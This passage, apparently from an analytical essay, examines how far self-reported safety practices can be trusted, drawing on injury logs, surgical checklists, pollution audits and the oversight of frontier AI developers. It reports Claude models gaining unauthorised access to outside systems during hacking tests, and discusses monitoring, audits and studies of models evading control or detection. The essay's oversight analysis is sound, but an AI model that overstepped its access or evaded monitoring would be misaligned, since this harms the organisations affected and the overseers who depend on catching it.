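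The remaining test used variance inflation factors, which show how well the other constructs predict each one. Each factor is 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a construct's variation that the others predict. All the values were below 3.0, so the others predicted less than two-thirds of the variation in any construct. That limit is generous, because two constructs on their own would have to correlate at 0.82 to reach it, and the spurious correlation of 0.37 gives a value of only 1.16. Passing all three tests is therefore little more reassuring than passing one, since the same spurious result would pass them all.

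Rotating the factors can also make Harman's test easier to pass. The test uses the first factor's share of the variation before rotation, but *AI Identity, Empowerment, and Mindfulness in Mitigating Unethical AI Use* (2025) reports a share of 21.2% after a varimax rotation, which spreads variation more evenly across factors to make them easier to interpret. In the eight-question example, rotation would cut the first factor's share from 48.9% to 36.9% for the same answers.

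### Why report them at all

A failed test can still be informative. If the first factor accounted for 70% of the variation in a survey of AI safeguards and incidents, the executives might be giving little more than a general opinion of their company. Testing routinely also stops researchers from reporting only the checks that turned out well. Some journal editors encourage the practice, including Memon, Thurasamy and colleagues (2023), whose checklists in *Addressing Common Method Bias, Operationalization, Sampling, and Data Collection Issues* include common-method bias among the items authors should report.

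*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of attitudes to AI, is an example of reporting a test for this bias without overclaiming. The first factor accounted for 37% of the variation. The paper describes this as suggestive evidence in line with the field's norms, and acknowledges that such tests can't rule the bias out.

Defenders also argue that there is usually little bias to find, but the average level of method variance in the eight-question example is enough to mislead. In *Common Methods Variance Detection in Business Research*, Fuller, Simmering and colleagues (2016) concluded from the simulation described earlier that only high levels distort results. If that were so, it would hardly matter that Harman's test misses lower ones.

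*Common Method Variance in IS Research* applied the marker technique to 216 published correlations from surveys in information systems research, and estimated that shared methods had inflated them by about 0.10 or less. Most of the significant correlations remained significant after the correction. Correcting for an inflation of 0.10 would weaken the consultancy's correlation from −0.3 to about −0.22, which would still be worth knowing. But the estimate leaves out whatever markers can't detect, including implicit theories.

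*Manipulating common method variance via experimental conditions* (2022) reports an experiment in which the usual corrections did not significantly change the results. The paper attributes this to the small impact of method variance, but corrections that don't work would also leave the results unchanged.

Spector doubts that method variance exists as a general problem, but he is also one of the harshest critics of the tests. In the panel discussion by Brannick and colleagues, he calls them "reviewer silencing" and warns that they create a false sense of security, because a study can pass them all and still suffer from a specific bias that nobody looked for. Publishing the correlation between every pair of questions would be more useful than reporting yet again that the first factor explains less than 50% of the variance. Readers could then check whether reported safeguards correlate more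 strongly with fewer incidents than with answers that safeguards should not affect, such as satisfaction with the company's office space.

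## What happened when reported practice was checked against records

The only way to tell whether the executives' answers to the consultancy's 500 questionnaires are true is to compare them with a measure that doesn't depend on the executives. None of the AI surveys that link safeguards to incidents did this, but researchers have made similar comparisons on building sites and in operating theatres, chemical plants and software projects. In several cases the records were unreliable too.

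### Injuries missing from company logs

American employers must log serious work injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. As with AI incidents, an injury gets into the log only if somebody reports it and somebody else decides it qualifies.

*Organizational Under-Reporting of Injury Rates* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical records. It also surveyed 1,390 employees to measure each company's safety climate, meaning the employees' shared view of how seriously the company takes safety. Companies with a poor safety climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for companies with a good one.

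Suppose one contractor has a poor climate and 200 injuries, and another of the same size has a good climate and 100. At those rates the first logs 38 injuries and the second logs 53, so the safer company looks more dangerous. A company with a poor climate would need about 2.8 times as many injuries as a competitor with a good climate before it looked worse in the logs. The detection bias illustrated earlier with invented figures can therefore be large enough in practice to reverse a comparison. A survey that took its outcomes from company logs would have the same error, even if the person supplying the outcomes was not the one reporting the practices.

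The employees' answers about safety climate helped to identify the companies whose logs were least complete. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, later studied the same question among 1,238 employees in 33 organisations. How supervisors enforced safety predicted the number of accidents employees left unreported more consistently than safety climate did. This later evidence is weaker in one respect, because employees described both their supervisors and their own unreported accidents.

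### Inspections chosen at random

If logs are this incomplete, researchers need another record of injuries to tell whether a safety measure works. They also need to account for why some organisations have the measure and others don't. Safety inspectors, for example, often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injury rates also usually fall after a sudden rise, with or without an inspection, so comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make the inspection look more useful than it was.

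California's safety regulator made a better test possible by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries by 26%.

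The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of logged injuries. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the company to improve them. More injuries then appear in the log, as if the inspection had caused them. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Inspections don't change the incentives to record compensation claims in the same way.

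The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn the workplaces it inspected, so they matched each one with another in the same industry and region. Because the study was not quite a randomised trial, a Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as moderate, although the review found that the inspected and matched workplaces had followed similar trends before the inspections.

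A larger federal programme did use a lottery that researchers could reconstruct. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, summarises it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Among 13,251 workplaces, those OSHA drew for inspection had 3% fewer injuries involving days off work over that year and the next three. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

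The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it selected and later inspected about a quarter of those it hadn't. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

These effects are worth having, but they are much smaller than the differences in the AI surveys and hard to detect. If a study of 13,251 workplaces could barely distinguish a 3% reduction from chance, a similar study of 500 would need a reduction of about 17%. If a survey of 500 companies reports a dramatic difference between those with and without a safeguard, that difference probably reflects something besides the safeguard's effect.

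Levine also warned Congress about a voluntary OSHA programme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. A company must have a below-average rate to join and stay in. Suppose 100 companies with average rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Their records will accurately show low injury rates and improvement, though the methods caused neither. An AI safety certificate that required few past incidents would produce the same pattern.

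### Checklists that nearly every hospital reported using

In the inspection studies, a regulator's records showed whether an inspection had taken place. For most safety practices, researchers have only the organisation's own report. Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, had to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist, which the team goes through around an operation. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, usually decided whether the team had completed it. The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% in every later period.

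Expectations for the World Health Organization's checklist were high. A 2009 study had found that deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. In pooled results from three studies, deaths fell by 43%. These studies compared hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, and at the time no randomised trial had shown that it worked.

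*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative health data to compare outcomes for about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the checklist was introduced with about 106,000 afterwards. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

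The checklist may still have had a useful benefit. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, and the margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range excludes a reduction close to 43% from the checklist as Ontario's hospitals introduced it.

Much of the argument that followed was about whether surgical teams had really used the checklist. In an editorial that accompanied the study, Lucian Leape of Harvard stressed how much depended on diligent implementation, and The Hospitalist reported his comments under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Robblee, Weiser and colleagues, 2014), a set of letters to the journal, took up his point. In a Longwoods article, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's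 methods and conclusions, and worried that the study would harm patients. They had a stake in the checklist's success, but they also knew how hospitals had adopted it.

Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence could explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. If the same were true in Ontario, and a completed checklist prevented 43% of deaths, deaths would fall by 0.39 × 43%, or about 17%, which is within the study's margin of error. The Ontario data are therefore compatible both with a checklist that works well but that staff often skip and with one that does very little, and the reported 98% compliance doesn't help us tell which is true.

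Comparing patients by whether the team completed the checklist wouldn't show whether it works either. At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before among patients whose checklist was complete, and 57% higher among those whose team hadn't completed any of it. Leaving a form blank is unlikely to have done so much harm. Teams may skip the form when a patient is in immediate danger, and Urbach and colleagues think such selection explains much of the difference. An AI survey that compares companies with and without a safeguard risks the same error.

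### A chemical industry programme without outside checks

Unlike the Ontario hospitals, which had to publish a figure, companies in Responsible Care mostly assessed themselves. The American chemical industry began this programme in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had worsened after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every year each company assessed its own progress and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive.

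These assessments did not require outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes also prescribed practices without specifying how much pollution should fall, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using emissions data that factories file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each factory's total with the level predicted by its size and industry.

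When the programme began, companies with unusually high emissions for their industry were more likely to be members. Afterwards, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, members' slower progress relative to their industry was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the programme did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

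The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported that it had adopted the codes and greatly reduced its pollution. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the codes may have had little to do with the reduction. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection from public pressure and then put in less effort, since membership made good and bad performers harder to tell apart. They also raise the possibility that the programme drew critics' attention to non-members, which then improved.

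The companies reported the emissions data themselves, although they were legally required to do so and the government had set the categories. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The data also leave out other things the codes covered, such as accidents and emergency planning.

The industry later changed Responsible Care. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme answered the findings by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

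### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

A third party has reasons to please whoever hires it. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Independent auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors, although the rules bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

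For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat auditors' measurements without warning the plants. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost up to 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

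With the regulator's help, the researchers then changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
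|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants with reformed audits, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

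False reporting must account for most of the gap under the ordinary system, though advance notice may explain part of it. The auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. But auditors under the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance, and their readings came much closer to the engineers'.

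Plants with reformed audits also polluted less afterward. Their emissions fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, or a little over half that if a few extreme readings are given less weight. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, so a survey limited to whether each plant complied would have missed most of the benefit.

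Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The auditors' readings jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this change mattered, though the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an auditor's findings can depend on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, and the same could be true of audits of AI companies. A ticked "independent audit" box on the consultancy's questionnaire doesn't show who did any of these things.

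### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Some surveys ask executives to judge an effect themselves, as McKinsey's did with investment in responsible AI. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how well people judge effects on their own work.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who knew their software projects well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

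The slowdown is a poor guide to current AI models, which are far more capable than those of early 2025. METR no longer found a slowdown in its follow-up, published in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those may be the tasks where it helps most.

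The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between the programmers' beliefs and the measurements is the important result for judging surveys. The programmers were experts describing work they had just done themselves, and they had little to gain from overstating the software's benefits. An executive is in a much worse position to judge whether a governance programme has prevented incidents across a whole company.

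The programmers also supplied the time measurements, recording their screens as they worked and noting how long each task took. Their reports of task length were accurate enough to reveal an effect that they had misjudged. With 16 people, the trial can't show much about whether those who felt the greatest benefit gained the most. If everyone overestimated the benefit by the same amount, a correlation based on their beliefs could still be right.

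### When managers' answers agreed with the accounts

Managers' answers have agreed better with objective measures when the subject was their company's financial performance. *On the validity of subjective measures of company performance* (Wall, Michie and colleagues, 2004) compared managers' ratings with objective measures in three separate samples of companies, and the two were positively related in all three. Ratings of one aspect of performance also agreed more closely with the objective measure of that aspect than with ratings of a different aspect. This is the test Campbell and Fiske proposed, and the result suggests that managers were giving more than a general opinion of their company.

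The study's third finding, and the most difficult one for critics of self-reports, was that the companies' other characteristics were related to performance in much the same way whether the researchers used ratings or objective figures. If managers had inflated the ratings out of generosity, the relationships should have been stronger with ratings.

This is evidence against the idea that a subjective outcome always invalidates a result. It is less reassuring about how accurately managers report their practices. If managers at profitable companies describe their practices too favorably, as Gardner and colleagues' experiment suggests, the correlations between practices and performance would be too strong with either measure of performance, and the two results would still agree.

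Managers probably rate financial performance accurately because others have already measured it. Accountants calculate profits and sales, directors discuss them, and a manager who misremembers them will soon be corrected. This may also explain why the HR managers described earlier agreed about payroll ratios but not about practices. Managers in the World Management Survey may have been poor judges of their own companies' management for the same reason, since no department regularly reports on management quality.

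The accuracy of an answer also depends on its consequences. Wall and colleagues collected ratings for research, so managers had little to lose by admitting to a poor year. Ontario's hospitals published their checklist figures, and Gujarat's regulator could cut off a polluting plant's electricity. In both places, the figures looked best where an honest answer could have hurt the hospital or plant. As the contractors' injury logs show, a legal duty to report doesn't remove this pressure unless somebody also checks the reports.

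Comparisons based on the logs were misleading because the contractors with the worst safety climate left out the largest share of injuries. As with flattering answers, the comparisons would have been less distorted if every contractor had left out the same share. Nobody could have known that the shares differed without checking the logs against the medical records.

On this evidence, the insurer's chief operating officer could probably report accurately how much the company spent on AI last year, how many AI systems it has bought, and whether an outside firm has audited them. Invoices or contracts record these facts, and none is very embarrassing. Her count of AI incidents is less trustworthy, as is her tick next to "continuous monitoring", which resembles the hospitals' 98%. Her opinion that the monitoring has prevented incidents is the least trustworthy of these answers.

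## Gathering credible evidence about the companies that build frontier models

Only about ten companies build the most capable AI models, so the consultancy's method would fail for them even if every answer were true. Suppose safeguards and incidents correlated at −0.3 across ten developers. The margin of error would run from −0.78 to +0.41, so the safeguards could be working very well or doing harm. Only a correlation stronger than about ±0.63 could be distinguished from chance.

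People most fear that frontier developers will cause a catastrophe, such as by building a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Suppose ten developers have each worked for five years without causing one. If every developer has the same yearly risk *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 50 company-years without one is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

| Yearly risk at each company | Chance of 50 company-years without a catastrophe | Chance of at least one next year among ten companies |
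|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% |
| 1% | 61% | 10% |
| 3% | 22% | 26% |
| 6% | 5% | 46% |

By the usual 5% standard, the clean record rules out only yearly risks above about 6%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 50. This is weak evidence of safety, and the calculation also assumes that next year's risk will be similar to past risk, although developers' models can now do far more than they could five years ago.

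If a safeguard halved a company's yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, a researcher comparing companies with and without it would need about 2,300 company-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five companies in each group, that would take more than 460 years. Evidence about frontier developers therefore has to come from studying each company closely and measuring less severe events as proxies.

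### Near misses as a stand-in

One possible stand-in is a model breaking into a computer system without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

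Anthropic first counted three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the organisation that ran the trial with programmers, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incident as serious.

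At the end of July, Anthropic could truthfully have told a researcher that it knew of three such incidents. A developer that reports none may have safer models, or it may never have looked for any.

Known incidents can help measure how well a search works. The wider scan found all four known incidents again, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this result can't rule out that the scan misses about half. All four incidents also arose in tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might do worse with other kinds. If staff planted 100 varied artificial incidents and the scan caught every one, the same calculation would put its detection rate at 97% or more.

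Frequent events also make experiments possible inside a single company. Suppose a developer's own AI agents do something forbidden once in every 10,000 runs, and the developer switches on an extra safeguard for a random half of 20 million runs. If the safeguard prevents a quarter of these actions, the count will be about 750 in the half with the safeguard and 1,000 in the other, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The developer would have to search both halves equally hard, because catching a larger share of the forbidden actions in the half with the safeguard could hide the benefit.

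The result is evidence about catastrophes only if the causes are similar. A safeguard that stops an agent's careless mistakes might do little against a model that is trying to avoid detection.

### Asking the companies

The best-known questionnaire for frontier developers is part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July. This edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Researchers gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas.

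Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Cumming (2025) noted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had also taken part in the previous edition, the first time so many had.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but the Index also favours companies that reply. Their answers give graders evidence that is missing for companies that didn't reply, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 points out of a possible 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud came sixth with 0.87, so even a very small amount of extra credit for answering could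 have decided their order.

The Index is still much better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because the graders can compare a company's answers with its conduct. A Meta executive could have truthfully reported on a questionnaire that the company had a whistleblowing policy. The graders gave that policy reasonable marks for quality, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

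However, the grades are expert opinions about practices and don't show whether the practices prevent harm. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute publishes only their average grades and keeps individual ones confidential, so readers can't check how closely the experts agreed. Some indicators measure agreement with a policy more than safety at the company. For example, one records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

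### Scoring what companies publish

Outsiders can score companies' public documents instead of using questionnaires. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about AI safety, security and trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that the company had kept its promise.

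The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Suppose ten of the 16 companies guard their weights well, but seven of them keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Only three companies, or 19%, would score. The result would also be 19% if only three companies guarded their weights and all three published proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept its promises without saying so, and that security is a legitimate reason for silence. They defend the method by noting that the companies made their commitments publicly and say they support transparency.

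Their scores measure what a member of the public could verify. A better scheme for finding out what companies do would record a company's silence separately from evidence that it had broken its promise. Each score would then become a range, which would show how little outsiders know. For example, if every zero for weight security reflected silence, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

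The scores also depend on when a company signed and what it sells. Apple joined in July 2024 and had five months to publish evidence, while the first signatories had 17. Wang and colleagues point out that some companies on the list hardly develop models, so a commitment to protect weights doesn't fit them well. The researchers used no leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself and could raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else.

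### How far an audit relies on the company's word

Auditors can look at what companies don't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much auditors have to take on trust.

At the first level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. If a developer said that it monitored its internal agents, for example, an auditor might read its description of the monitoring and test the model involved. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

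At AAL-2, the auditor needs more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the organisation as a whole. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor might interview the staff who handle alerts and compare their accounts with the logs, but could still be misled if the company chose which logs to show.

At AAL-3, auditors assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, they can rule out any material deception by the company. For example, they would have to establish that the company wasn't running an additional, undisclosed group of agents. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even a thorough audit leaves some room for a dishonest company to hide things.

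An audit can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if audits became routine. But their proposal includes safeguards against auditors becoming too close to developers, such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between the two, and a nonprofit body that oversees auditors using government-approved standards.

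### The same conclusion for different reasons

A review of Anthropic's safety claims shows what an outsider can learn even from a company's own account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is when an AI model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It based this conclusion on the claims that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

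Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October, in what they call a relatively lightweight review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

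Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train models to behave well. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

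The reasons behind a low estimate matter because the models keep improving. In this invented example, a developer and a reviewer multiply three probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe:

| | Model tries to cause it | Model is capable of it | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer, current model | 25% | 0.05% | 80% | 0.01% |
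| Developer, stronger model | 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, stronger model | 25% | 10% | 80% | 2% |

The developer and the reviewer agree completely about the current model, but for a stronger one, the reviewer's risk estimate is 20 times the developer's. A survey that asked both whether catastrophic risk was low would record identical answers. Their agreement is also not evidence that the safeguards work, since the reviewer expects them to fail four times out of five.

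Counting a company's safeguards can miss gaps in them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's own report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters against dangerous uses) that the company hadn't noticed earlier. A well-informed executive surveyed during those months could have reported in good faith that the classifiers were in place. According to the post, Anthropic had also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

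Outside reviewers can improve a company's account as well as judge it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February report said about AI that automates research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost as much access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and a workspace, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish about risk, though it can still require redactions.

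Access on this scale lets evaluators compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall factor above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers a different impression from the one Anthropic's staff had.

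METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagrees with Anthropic about whether they had crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. METR thinks it plausible that they already had, which could affect Anthropic's obligations.

The public can check little of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern because faster progress elsewhere could add to the danger, but a company might give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing fact.

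METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, which is a limitation because METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly mean several things. But they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone, and they know which important evidence METR couldn't discuss.

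### OpenAI's assessors and the dispute over access

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of OpenAI's models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

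Both pilots are narrow in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the tests OpenAI runs for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month, six-person project on whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo planned to examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

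| Assessment | What the assessors could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions; it used neither |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but redactions; METR can disclose that it had to redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | An agreed part of training, testing and internal use | Its findings, with redactions and possible delays, and an account of its limits |
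| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Its findings, with redactions and possible delays |

Critics soon objected that OpenAI had promised more. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but agrees that it hasn't kept the pledge.

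By early December, Apollo was complaining that its access had shrunk further. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it.

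Outsiders can't settle who is right without access to the contract. They know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public. If Apollo had lacked that right and later reported finding no attempts at subversion, readers might have assumed that it had looked at everything. OpenAI and Anthropic would both answer yes to a survey question about whether a developer "gives independent evaluators access".

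### Whether the evaluators are independent

An evaluator with good access can still be too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have to step aside if she had lived with or dated the people whose books she was checking.

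METR has publicly called an argument by Anthropic, its client, far from adequate, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. But outsiders can't see criticisms that an evaluator softened or never wrote down, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to withhold some.

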